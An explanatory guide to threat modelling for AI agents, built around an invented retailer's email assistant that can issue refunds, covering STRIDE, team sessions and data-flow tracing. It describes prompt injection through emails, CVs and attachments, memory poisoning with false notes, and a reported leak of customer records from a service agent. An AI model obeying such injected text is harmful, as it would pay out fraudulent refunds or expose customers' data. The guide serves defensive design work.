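# Threat modelling for AI systems: finding the credible threats as a team

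## What is threat modelling, and what changes when a system contains an AI model?

Threat modelling is the practice of analysing a representation of a system, usually a diagram, to find what could go wrong with its security and decide what to do about it. Teams apply it to software, networks, connected devices and business procedures. It is most useful at the design stage, when the plan is still easy to revise, and teams repeat it as the system changes.

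As an invented example, a retailer plans to use a "mailbox assistant" for customer service. The assistant is an agent, meaning an AI system that produces text and also uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code. It runs on a language model, reads customer emails, looks up customer records and internal documents, sends replies, and issues refunds of up to $200 without anyone's approval. Before switching it on, the retailer would want to know how somebody could cheat it and what it might give away by mistake.

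### The four questions

Most current threat modelling follows four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Adam Shostack (2024) says he developed their wording between 2006 and 2014, and explains why he chose each phrase.

- *What are we working on?* The team describes the system, often by drawing it. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building", because "building" invites people to reopen every finished part, where changes cost the most.
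- *What can go wrong?* The team looks for trouble: a stranger obtains another customer's order history, say, or the assistant refunds the same parcel twice. The plain wording lets executives and engineers answer together without first arguing over what counts as a threat.
- *What are we going to do about it?* The team can reduce a problem, remove it, pass it to someone else or accept it. Lowering the refund limit to $50 would reduce the possible loss from each refund. Taking away the refund tool would remove it.
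- *Did we do a good enough job?* The team compares the diagram with the system as it really runs, checks that every problem has a decision beside it, and tests the remedies.

Shostack's own version of the last question is "Did we do a good job?" The words "good enough" come from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by Shostack and fourteen other practitioners. The Manifesto also ranks people and collaboration above methods and tools. Shostack grants that the softer wording can help organisations that are just starting, but he objects that it is hard to say what "good enough" would be.

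### Basic vocabulary

A bakery that takes cake orders by telephone can illustrate the main terms. The baker writes each order, with the customer's name and address, in a notebook on the counter.

An *asset* is anything worth protecting that is in the system or can be reached through it. The addresses are an asset, and so is the correctness of the orders, since a wrong entry means a wasted cake. A threat-modelling guide from Tufts University also counts intangible assets such as customer trust.

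A *threat* is a way an asset could be harmed, whether or not anyone has tried it. A visitor might photograph the addresses, or someone might spill coffee on the page. Accidents like the spill count because *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system's resources.

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that allows the threat to happen. Here, it is that the notebook lies open within reach of the queue. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, as in the definitions that NIST, the US standards agency, collects in its glossary. A photographed page might be unlikely but serious, while a coffee stain might be likely but minor.

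A *data-flow diagram* is a drawing of the system's parts and the data moving between them. In its simplest form, it has four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*). In the bakery, these are the customer, taking an order, the notebook, and the details passing from the telephone to the page.

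A *trust boundary* is a line in that diagram where data or control passes between parts trusted to different degrees. The telephone line crosses one. A caller who gives a regular customer's name and asks to change the delivery address may not be that customer, so the baker should check before writing anything down.

### STRIDE, a list of six threat types

"What can go wrong?" is hard to answer from scratch, so many teams use a list of prompts. The best known is STRIDE, an acronym for six types of threat. Here is how they apply to the mailbox assistant.

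- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, as when a fraudster writes from a forged customer address.
- Tampering is changing data without permission, for instance the purchase price in a customer's record.
- Repudiation is doing something and then denying it when no evidence can settle the matter, as when a customer disowns a refund request and the logs do not show which email led to the payment.
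- Information disclosure is exposing data to people who should not see it, such as one customer's address in a reply to another.
- Denial of service is making the system unavailable, perhaps by flooding the mailbox with enormous attachments.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers beyond those granted, as when a customer who may only request a refund finds a way to trigger one.

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote the list at Microsoft and published it on 1 April 1999 in Interface, an internal company journal. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the paper wasn't publicly available for more than a decade. Its examples are dated (Windows NT, Office macros, forged network packets), but the six types are still used.

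To use STRIDE, a team considers which of the six threat types could apply to each element of the diagram. STRIDE is more a memory aid than a classification. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the types overlap heavily, since an attacker who gains extra privileges can then tamper with data. The Tufts guide recommends the list to beginners, who might otherwise overlook a whole type of threat, but warns that it may miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker would catch.

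### Research assumptions and red teaming

In machine-learning research, "threat model" also means a set of stated assumptions about the attacker. These typically cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, the terms used in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019).

Suppose researchers propose an image classifier that resists manipulation. They might assume that the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the classifier, and can alter an image only slightly. They would write the limit on alterations as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, D measures the difference between them, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The limit makes the researchers' claim testable, because the claim is false if any alteration within the limit fools the classifier, but not if only larger alterations do.

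Carlini and colleagues accept that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, but defend them as a basis for careful work. A retailer cannot choose its opponent in this way. No rule limits how much a fraudster's email can differ from a normal customer's, so part of the team's work is to find out what a fraudster could actually send.

Red teaming, unlike threat modelling, needs a system to attack, because its purpose is to show how a real adversary would get in. Threat modelling can start on a whiteboard before any code exists. A red team can use the threat model to choose its targets, and the threat modelling team can correct the threat model when an attack succeeds by a route that wasn't in it.

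*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can go wrong when the specialists work separately. Of the papers it compares, none of the 69 on conventional red teaming recorded an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 on AI red teaming reported scanning or vulnerability analysis. Attackers take whichever way in is easiest, so a threat model of the mailbox assistant has to cover the mail server and the customer database as well as the language model.

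### What an AI model changes

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026) names three properties that set AI systems apart in threat modelling: nondeterminism, a bias towards following instructions, and expansion through tools and memory.

The bias towards following instructions matters most for the mailbox assistant, because the retailer's instructions ("be polite, refund damaged goods") and the stranger's email reach the model as one stream of text. The model predicts what comes next in that text, one small piece at a time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that nothing in this process inherently separates instructions from data. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV instructing a recruiter's CV-scoring model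 to approve it for interview, and the model may comply.

In *prompt injection*, text placed in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type the text directly. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text in an email, web page or document that the system later takes in, so the attacker needs no access to the system.

The same confusion occurs in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database in a form that it cannot run as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent and may never have one. Filters that search for suspicious phrases are not a reliable substitute, since an attacker can always reword the request. He therefore emphasises limiting what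 the system can do, and cites the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The mailbox assistant's design breaks this rule, because the assistant reads mail from anyone and can pay out $200.

AI models differ from ordinary software, but the difference is easy to overstate. Sinha and colleagues note that conventional software and hardware also have flaws that nobody can fully patch, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and flaws in the protocol that routes traffic across the internet. Engineers patch the specific attacks they know about, make other attacks harder and add further layers of defence. A team working with an AI model should expect to work this way from the start.

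Nondeterminism means that the same input can produce different outputs. If a tester sends the assistant a malicious email and the assistant refuses to act on it, the tester has learned about only one run. Repeated tests can still miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that, in general, a system with random behaviour that fails once in a billion tries has just under a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in a million random trials. Attackers also look for inputs that work instead of trying them at random. The team therefore has to consider the range of possible behaviour, including rare, damaging failures.

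Tools and memory let an error affect later steps. When a chatbot with no tools writes something false, it does no damage until a person relies on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes an agent as working in a loop, in which the system uses the model's output to carry out a step and then returns the result to the model as new input. Hostile text that enters at any turn of the loop can steer the later ones. If the mailbox assistant also kept notes on past conversations, a false line in one email ("this customer has a standing refund agreement") could end up in the notes and shape a decision weeks later, when the original email is no longer in view. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* observes that failures often arise where components join, as this one would.

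A few attacks besides prompt injection recur throughout the literature. *Data poisoning* is tampering with the data a model learns from or retrieves, to change its behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for training data, while Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also apply it to manipulated data that enters a working system, such as a doctored refund policy among the assistant's internal documents. *Model extraction* is working out a model's design or its internal numerical settings, for example by sending it many queries. A retailer that rents its model from a supplier has less reason to worry about extraction than the supplier does. *Training-data leakage* occurs when a model's answers include material from its training data, which an attacker can provoke with suitable prompts.

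Teams can extend STRIDE to cover some of this. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) widens tampering to include contaminating training data, and treats jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions) as the AI form of elevation of privilege. But a team working from the six types might not think of these threats unprompted.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three AI-oriented methods to a real system similar to the mailbox assistant, which processes customers' emails and generates market reports. They compared the results with a list of ten leading risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security foundation. The method built on STRIDE identified threats of data poisoning and disclosure but not prompt injection. The other two identified prompt injection at all four AI-assisted processes they examined. None of the three identified what OWASP calls excessive agency, which roughly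 means giving a system more power to act than is safe. In the mailbox assistant, the refund tool would be an example. The trial cannot establish how common such gaps are, because it covered only one system and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which OWASP category. But it is a reason not to assume that a method described as being for AI covers prompt injection and excessive agency.

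### Every threat, or the credible ones

The diagram in that trial had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Checking each of these 46 elements against all six STRIDE types would mean asking 276 questions, before adding any attacks specific to AI.

A team facing numbers like these can try exhaustive enumeration, which means listing every threat to every part of the system before choosing among them. Or it can concentrate on credible threats, those for which it can name a plausible source, a working path through this particular system, and a harm that matters. Concentrating on credible threats leaves more time to study each one, but relies more on the team's early judgement of what is likely and what to leave out.

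## Who should take part, and how is a session run?

To concentrate on credible threats, a team has to judge early what is likely, and no single person at the retailer knows enough to do that. The engineers who connected the mailbox assistant to the customer database know which records it can fetch, including any that the official diagram leaves out. A data scientist knows how the model tends to fail, for example by giving in when a customer repeats a demand. Security staff know how attackers work. The product manager knows why the refund limit is $200, the lawyer knows what the retailer owes a customer whose address leaks, and the support staff have read many dishonest refund claims.

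### What each specialist tends to miss

In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) observe that the skills of security engineers and data scientists "typically do not overlap". They supply questions for the two groups to work through together, without expecting either to learn the other's job. The questions include how the team would know if somebody had tampered with its data, and how it would notice outputs that are wrong but cause no error report. For the mailbox assistant, a data scientist could say how often a wrong answer looks normal, and an engineer could say what the logs record. The team needs both answers to know whether it would catch a bad refund.

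Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that they generally lacked the practical knowledge to secure machine-learning systems. Many security analysts assumed that the standard toolkits for building models already resisted manipulation. Some organisations left the problem to their suppliers, and only six were ready to assign staff to it.

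*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) draws on 15 interviews with machine-learning practitioners. Thirteen of them mentioned a defence, and all thirteen named a conventional one, such as passwords or encryption. Only eight named a defence specific to machine learning. The published version, *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, adds that the practitioners thought about whole workflows with many components, while most academic research considers a single model. Threat modelling needs that habit, since an attack on the mailbox assistant would pass through several components.

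Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, identified three barriers to defending models. Practitioners lacked motivation and teaching from their employers, they could not assess their own risk, and their organisations put other goals first. Including security staff in a session could help practitioners assess their risk. It would do little to change an employer's priorities, which is one reason to invite somebody with authority over the schedule.

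People's concerns also seem to depend on what they have learned. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 industrial practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they perceived threats. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. However, that survey had only 12 respondents, and ten of them had worked in machine learning, which left only two for comparison.

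Agents widen the gap in security expertise. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that typical developers and users no longer have the expertise to deal with all the ways into an agent. Developers often give the language model vaguely worded instructions and rely on it for security, or they leave security to end users who cannot fully assess the risks.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) divides the duties among decision makers, AI practitioners and cybersecurity practitioners. At the retailer, the decision makers would set the refund limit and accept any remaining risk, the AI practitioners would build and test the assistant, and the cybersecurity practitioners would protect and monitor the systems around it. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to its earlier guidelines, advises system owners to map an agent's workflow and look for points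 an attacker could exploit. Dividing the duties makes it clear who must act on a threat, but it can also lead each group to examine only its own part of the workflow, which is a good reason to draw up the list of threats together.

None of these groups includes the customers. Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025), in *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, interviewed 23 researchers who study how people define and deal with threats in their own lives. The interviewees followed no fixed procedure, relying on long preparation and on their relationships with participants, and they struggled to turn their findings into practical change. A retailer is unlikely to do this kind of research for one feature, but its support staff can pass on some of what customers have told them. They may know, for instance, that a violent former partner could write in to ask for a customer's new address, which a team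 thinking only about refund fraud could easily miss.

### The Manifesto's values and warnings

The authors of the Threat Modeling Manifesto recommend "varied viewpoints", by which they mean a diverse team with the right subject experts from different functions. Besides people and collaboration, they value:

- finding and fixing design problems over ticking compliance boxes;
- a growing understanding over a snapshot;
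- doing threat modelling over talking about it;
- continuous refinement over a single delivery.

Continuous refinement matters for the mailbox assistant because its behaviour can change after the session ends. The supplier may replace the language model, or the retailer may give the assistant another tool.

The Manifesto also names four "anti-patterns", or habits that get in the way.

- *Hero Threat Modeler* is the belief that the work depends on inborn ability or a special mindset. In a session on an AI system, the hero is often the one person who has read about prompt injection. Everyone else waits for that person's list, and the support clerk who knows how refund fraud works stays quiet.
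- *Admiration for the Problem* means analysing a problem without reaching a practical remedy. Prompt injection invites this, because it makes for entertaining demonstrations and has no complete fix. Somebody has to ask whether the assistant needs to issue refunds without approval at all.
- *Tendency to Overfocus* means dwelling on one attacker, asset or technique and losing sight of the whole. A team that spends its time on the language model may never get to the mail server.
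- *Perfect Representation* is the search for one ideal diagram. The authors prefer several, because each may expose different problems. A drawing of data flows shows where the text of an email goes, and a drawing of who approves what would show that nobody checks a refund.

The Manifesto's authors offer all this as a distillation of their experience, and cite no trials.

### A 90-minute session

Ninety minutes is a reasonable length for a session on one small part of a system, though no standard sets a length. The retailer might begin with refunds, from the arrival of a customer's email to the payment.

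The system owner is responsible for the assistant and can explain how it works today. A few days before the session, they circulate a simple system diagram and a list of what the assistant can read and do. A facilitator, preferably someone who did not design the assistant, invites six or eight people and keeps time on the day. A scribe writes down threats, assumptions and decisions, and should have no other job in the session because it is hard to take good notes while arguing.

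In the first ten minutes, the facilitator sets the scope by saying which part of the system the group will examine and what it will leave for later, and checks that everyone means the same thing by "threat". The system owner then takes about fifteen minutes to explain the diagram. Even basic questions are useful at this point. If the lawyer asks where the assistant keeps old emails and two engineers give different answers, the group has found something to investigate.

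Next, everyone silently writes down threats for ten minutes, one to a note. The support clerk might write "photo of somebody else's broken vase", the engineer "two emails about one parcel, two refunds", and the security analyst "hidden text in an attachment tells the assistant to pay". Because they write before any discussion, nobody has heard the manager's opinion yet, and quiet people produce as many notes as talkative ones.

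For the next 35 minutes, the group follows one email through the diagram. At each step, people place their notes where the trouble would occur, and the facilitator asks what would have to be true for it to happen. The hidden-text note belongs where the assistant reads the attachment. If the engineer says the assistant cannot open attachments, the scribe records that as an assumption, with the name of someone who will check it. When the group gets stuck on a note, the facilitator sets it aside and moves on.

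The group spends the last twenty minutes making decisions. Each threat it wants to act on becomes a ticket in the system the team already uses to track its work, with one named owner and a date. A ticket should be specific enough for an engineer to finish and a tester to check, such as "Block a second refund on the same order number" rather than "Improve refund security". If the group cannot agree on whether an attack is feasible, the ticket is to investigate that question.

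### How three UK departments do it

Three parts of the UK government have published accounts of how they do threat modelling: the Government Digital Service in *Threat Modelling*, the Home Office in *Threat modelling*, and the Ministry of Justice in *Threat Modelling of MoJ Forms* (2023), a blog post about a tool for building online forms. None deals with AI in particular.

| | GDS | Home Office | Ministry of Justice |
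|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Three sessions, with time for written input between them | "Little and often", as part of design sessions | One exercise within a two-week work cycle |
| People | Developers, security and information-assurance staff; ideally user researchers and product managers too | The whole team; security staff useful but not essential | The whole team, with an invitation to security colleagues |
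| Ranking | Reward to the attacker minus difficulty, each scored 0 to 5 | No scoring method given | Severity times probability, each scored 0 to 3 |
| Follow-up | Review every two months, usually for 90 minutes; new sessions yearly or before major changes | Agreed actions join the team's list of planned work | A living document that grows with each new feature |

The ranking methods can score the same threat differently. GDS scores how valuable the outcome is to the attacker, so a leaked address that no thief would pay for scores low, even if the leak puts a customer in danger. The Ministry of Justice scores the damage, so the same leak would score higher.

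The Home Office advises teams to start by modelling changes to a system rather than the whole system, and warns that trying to build a "perfect" threat model is often counterproductive. Its view that security staff are optional suits familiar changes, such as a new field on a web form, but suits an agent less well. Even a large group of developers is unlikely to think of indirect prompt injection if none of them has heard of it.

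The Ministry of Justice team says it had no time for a formal exercise, so it assessed each threat with the platform's existing protections in place. One threat was that a form might go out for testing without a password and reveal an unannounced policy. The team scored this 2 for severity and 2 for probability, giving 4, and decided to warn users. It later made passwords compulsory for test forms.

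The first session was "gruelling" because the team started with a blank page. The post therefore recommends starting with an example, but warns that the group may then get stuck on that threat. It also recommends an agenda, since people drift into telling "cyber stories". The writer believes that involving the whole team gave better coverage, including of non-technical threats, but admits that the exercise did not cover everything.

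Short exercises like these are partly a response to agile development, which most software teams now use. Agile teams build in cycles of a few weeks, which leaves little room for a long analysis at the start. *Adopting threat modelling in agile software development projects* (Bernsmed, Cruzes and colleagues, 2022) describes threat modelling as a key activity that agile teams have found challenging to adopt. It draws on four studies, including observation of five teams in one organisation, interviews with eight people from four organisations, and a survey of 45 students. Some of the same researchers had noted in *Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects* (2018) that few agile projects used it. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) reports that an exploratory study by Bernsmed's group found 21 challenges across five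 agile projects in one company. The study concluded that teams need to understand properly how to identify threats before STRIDE is of much use to them.

### Two games for non-specialists

Games are one way to give that help to people who don't work in security. *Fast, Cheap, Good* (Shostack, 2022) describes two games as part of a wider case for lightweight methods.

Shostack designed the card game Elevation of Privilege. The deck has six suits, one for each STRIDE type, and each card from 2 to ace has a hint. Players sit around a diagram of their own system and take turns trying to connect their cards to it. A game takes about an hour. The 8 of Information Disclosure, for example, has the hint that an attacker could get information through a search indexer or a logger. At the retailer, a support clerk holding that card could ask whether the assistant's logs contain whole customer emails,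 and who can read them. The clerk needs no security training, because the idea is on the card.

The evidence that the game works is mostly anecdotal. Shostack reports success stories from players as young as six and from companies that hold weekly sessions, and other organisations have produced variants. This shows that people like the game enough to keep playing it, but not that they find more threats than they would with a plain list. The cards also follow STRIDE, so for an AI system they could miss prompt injection, as the STRIDE-based method did in the trial by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues. The retailer could write a few extra cards, such as "An attacker can hide instructions in something the assistant reads."

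Security Fictions is a role-playing game for two. One player poses as an enemy of the system with a specific aim, such as finding out where a user lives. The other, an engineer, plays an insider who wants to help, and the two work out how to achieve that aim. A round takes between 15 minutes and an hour. The rules invite players to set their ethical concerns aside so they can discuss behaviour they would not normally talk about at work. At the retailer, an engineer might say, "I'd just put it in the delivery notes, the assistant reads those too", revealing an attack route that nobody had written down.

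Researchers tried Security Fictions with software developers, including some who did not specialise in security. The players enjoyed it and came up with realistic threats. A user interface designer found an attack that relied on a misleading feature of the screen, a kind of threat that technical checklists tend to miss. The trial, which Shostack calls exploratory, supports the claim that non-specialists can contribute this way, but does not show whether they do better than in an ordinary discussion.

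### Do mixed teams do better?

Most of the advice to use mixed teams is practitioner opinion. The Manifesto recommends them, GDS expects them to bring more varied perspectives, and the Ministry of Justice team felt its coverage had improved but had no second team to compare itself with.

A large test of mixed teams in security found no benefit. Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues (2021), in *The best laid plans or lack thereof*, analysed 208 sessions of a tabletop game with 948 players, who included security specialists, police officers, auditors, lawyers and company directors. Each team had to protect a small hydroelectric company over four rounds, with $100,000 a round to spend on defences such as firewalls, staff training and cameras. After each round, the game master announced which attacks had succeeded.

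About half the teams had members from different backgrounds. Of these, 32% went bankrupt, compared with 28% of the teams whose members all had the same background, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also measured each team's diversity with the Shannon index, which rises with the number of backgrounds and with how evenly the members are spread among them. Among teams that avoided bankruptcy, the more diverse ones did very slightly better (a correlation of 0.11), but this could also be chance (p = 0.09). No profession, including security specialists, did significantly better than the rest.

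This is a good reason not to assume that a mixed team will make better decisions. But the game leaves out the main reason for mixing a threat-modelling team, which is that its members know different things about the system. The company was fictional, so every player knew equally little about it, and nobody could point out an error in the diagram as an engineer at the retailer could. The players also chose defences from a menu, while a threat-modelling team has to think of the threats. The researchers did not assign people to teams at random, so mixed and uniform teams may have differed in other ways.

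Other work on the question has not gone beyond proposing experiments. *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (2022) proposes one, and Tuma and Mbaka propose a partial replication of earlier STRIDE experiments that would add gender, nationality and educational background. Half of Tuma and Mbaka's students would look for threats in the same diagram of a home monitoring system, and the other half would rank a ready-made list of threats and propose remedies. Every student would work alone, so the results could show differences between individuals but would not test the effect of mixing them in a group.

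A better test would give mixed and uniform teams the same real system and count the correct threats each team found. Recordings would help explain the result. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) shows that this is practical. The researchers recorded and transcribed two industrial teams' sessions, then coded when people developed an attack, discussed its feasibility or relied on an assumption. More simply, the retailer can have people put their job on each note during the silent writing, so that the scribe can later count the useful threats that only one profession thought of. If the support clerk's notes never add anything, the clerk's time may be better used elsewhere.

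### How groups go wrong

As in any meeting, junior people may defer to senior ones. If a director says early on that customers would never attack a refund system, a junior analyst may keep a good objection to herself. There is little evidence on this from security. In *Impact of Gender on the Evaluation of Security Decisions*, Mbaka and Tuma (2023) showed 188 computer-science students the same proposals from a fictional analyst, whom they called either Anna or Frank and described as either senior or junior. The students rated the analysts as equally skilled. However, ratings counted as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.8 on a five-point scale, which could hide a modest bias. The students also risked nothing by disagreeing with a "senior" analyst in an anonymous survey, unlike an employee whose manager is in the room.

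In the same experiment, women judged the proposed remedy less agreeable than men did. This suggests that a group's make-up can affect which objections come up, though it doesn't show who was right.

The evidence that people fix on one idea is clearer. Shreeve and colleagues had usable recordings of eight teams of security specialists. Most teams put firewalls first without considering whether a firewall would help ("you've got to have a Firewall, haven't you?"). Some paid for information about attackers, dismissed it, and then fell to the attacks it described. One team noticed early that the company was copying its databases across the internet without encryption. The weakness was real, but the team spent so long on it that it neglected the other systems and went bankrupt.

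That team was also the only one of the eight to use any kind of threat model. It took its list of four threats from a talk on risks to small businesses that its members had heard earlier that day, and only later realised that a power company might interest foreign governments. The Ministry of Justice's warning about opening examples applies here too. A facilitator can reduce the risk by waiting until people have written their own notes, then offering several examples of different kinds, such as a fraud, an accident and a leak.

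Specialists can also misunderstand each other without noticing. Several of the recorded teams expected a "threat assessment" to list the weaknesses in their own systems, even after reading a card that explained it would describe attackers. A data scientist and a security engineer can do so even more easily, since "threat model" means different things in their fields. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts in AI and security, and their *AI Security Priorities* includes shared terminology among the field's priorities. Until the field has shared terms, a facilitator can ask anyone who uses a disputed word to point to the place on the diagram where the trouble would start.

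## How does the team trace data flows and assets?

Before looking for threats, the team needs a list of what it wants to protect and a diagram of the system as it actually runs. People can only point to places that the diagram includes. A diagram of the mailbox assistant with one box marked "AI" and arrows to the mailbox, the customer database and the payment system would omit most of the places where problems could start.

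### The assistant and its assets

The retailer rents the assistant's language model from a supplier, which runs the model on its own computers. The retailer's engineers wrote the rest of the assistant as ordinary software. This software receives each email with its attachments, since customers send photographs of damaged goods. It pays refunds of up to $200 through a payment company and passes larger ones to a support employee, who logs in to an internal website to approve them.

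The engineers mention a feature that the product manager's description left out. The assistant writes a short note after each conversation and reads it when the same customer writes again.

The team lists these assets:

- *Customer records* contain names, addresses and order histories. An attacker might want to read them or change them.
- *Refund money* is at risk well beyond $200, because the limit applies to each refund and nothing in the plan limits their number. A hundred false refunds could cost $20,000.
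- *Internal documents* include the refund policy and the prices the retailer pays its wholesalers. The prices have to stay secret. The policy is public, but it has to stay accurate because the assistant relies on it.
- *The correctness of replies* matters because customers act on them. A wrong answer about whether a recalled heater is safe could injure someone.
- *The retailer's email account* lets whoever controls it write to customers in the retailer's name.

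Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage. It gives no figures for this, but correctness is easy to list and then forget, because nobody has said what it means. The team could give testers something to check by defining a correct reply as one that names the right order, states the refund policy in force on the date of purchase, and promises nothing the retailer has not agreed to.

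Some assets matter only because they lead to others. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) gives the example of encrypted personal data. A thief needs both the data and the key, so the key is an asset even though it is worth nothing by itself. At the retailer, a support employee's password is another such asset.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel also ask what an attacker could do to each asset. Besides the familiar abilities to read and write, AI systems often give attackers a weaker one, the ability to contribute new material without seeing or changing what is already there. Every customer can contribute to the assistant's notes by sending a message.

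### What belongs on the diagram

The data-flow diagram has four external entities: the email sender, the support staff, the model supplier and the payment company. Its three processes are a mail server that receives and sends email, a prompt builder that gathers the model's input text, and a tool handler that carries out the model's tool calls. Its four data stores contain the customer records, the internal documents, the assistant's notes and the logs.

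An email travels from its sender through the mail server to the prompt builder, which adds the retailer's instructions and any notes on that customer, then sends everything to the supplier's model. If the model returns text that requests an action, such as looking up an order, the tool handler performs it and gives the result to the prompt builder, which sends the model a longer prompt. This repeats until the model produces a reply. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, describes this loop as the standard design and adds that it can end when the agent runs out of budget or refuses.

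The team draws trust boundaries between the internet and the mail server, around the prompt builder, between the model's output and the tool handler, between the retailer and each outside company, and at the staff login.

Trust boundaries drawn for another system may not fit. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which proposes a filter for the data that agents send to their tools, treats the boundary between user and agent as trusted because the user has chosen to use the agent. The retailer cannot assume this, because its assistant works for the retailer and the people who write to it are strangers.

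A diagram like this might be enough for ordinary software, but Microsoft advises teams working on AI systems to also map prompt construction, memory, tools, external data and points of human approval.

#### Prompt assembly

The prompt builder needs its own boundary because it joins text from people with very different authority. *Silent Egress* (2026) locates an agent's trust boundary at this component. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes how an agent chooses each action from what it has in front of it. As a formula, this is

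a_t ~ f(p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

where a_t is the action at step t, f is the language model, p is the request that began the task, Tr_{t−1} is the record of earlier actions and their results, and M_t is the agent's memory. The sign ~ means that the choice is partly random. In this scheme, the memory includes both the system's standing instructions and summaries of past conversations. The retailer's refund rules and a note drawn from a stranger's email therefore enter the model under the same symbol, and nothing in the formula ranks one above the other.

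The team can deal with this by noting on the diagram who or what wrote each piece of text that goes into the prompt. Some pieces have more than one author. In a customer's record, for example, the retailer's software fills in the price of an order and the customer types the delivery notes.

#### Retrieved documents

When the assistant searches the internal documents, the search software converts the query into a list of numbers and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. It compares meaning but doesn't check whether a passage is authoritative, so an abandoned draft of the refund policy may match a customer's question better than the current version.

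The team should also find out where the document store's contents come from. The company search system that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues examine draws on email and chat as well as formal documents. If the retailer added old support emails to its store to help the assistant answer common questions, its "internal" documents would include text written by past customers.

#### Memory

*MemLineage* (2026) describes an agent's memory as a set of entries that the agent or its surrounding software writes. A search step later inserts some of these entries into a new prompt. In the paper's scheme, each writer signs its entries with a cryptographic key. If the assistant writes "this customer has a standing refund agreement", the signature helps show who wrote the entry but would not by itself prove that the agreement exists.

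*From Storage to Steering* (2026) explains that corrupted memories can change which tools an agent picks during later, ordinary tasks. The attacker doesn't need a malicious tool or a break-in. Storing the system's policies separately from users' notes does not prevent this, because the agent still consults the notes when it plans.

#### Tool permissions

The diagram should show what each tool can do, which is often more than anyone intended. The assistant needs one customer's record at a time, but the engineers may have given the tool handler a database account that can read every customer's record. Mitchell (2025) reported in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that security researchers had extracted full customer records from a customer-service agent built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft has since patched the problem.

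Data also leaves through tools. *ToolMinimize* points out that a tool's operator is a separate party with its own data policies, and that one request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls. To refund a lamp, the payment company needs the order number and the amount, but not the customer's email about the lamp.

#### Outside suppliers

The retailer cannot inspect how its supplier trained the model, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that it need not assume the worst. The team can write down its assumptions about the model and justify each one from records of the model's origin, the producer's reputation, and how widely others have used and studied the model. Reputation is weak evidence against a careful attacker. But the team can reuse a written assumption for other products that run on the same model, and check it again when the supplier releases a new version.

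Governments have begun to recommend similar records. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to the technology publication TechInformed, the guidance recommends lists of approved tools and a "software bill of materials", a detailed inventory of a system's components. For the mailbox assistant, the inventory should include the model's exact version and whether the supplier can replace it without notice.

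#### Human approval

A support employee has to approve refunds above $200. If that rule exists only as a sentence in the prompt ("ask a colleague about refunds over $200"), the model may not follow it, or an email may contain text that makes the model disregard it. If the tool handler blocks refunds above $200 until an employee approves them, nothing the model writes can change that. Both designs produce the same arrow on a simple diagram, so the team should write beside it how the rule is enforced.

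### One email, from arrival to reply

Suppose someone writes from a customer's email address to say that a $64 lamp, order 4471, arrived cracked and to request a refund. The team traces the email through the system and asks at each step who wrote the data, what the data can influence, what the component is allowed to do, and what would happen if the model misread the data.

At the mail server, the author is whoever sent the email, who may not be the customer because a sender can forge the "from" line. The "from" address has a lot of influence because the assistant uses it to decide whose record to open. The mail server may accept or reject the message, but it cannot verify that the sender owns the account. A mistake about the sender's identity here, before the model has read anything, would carry through every later step.

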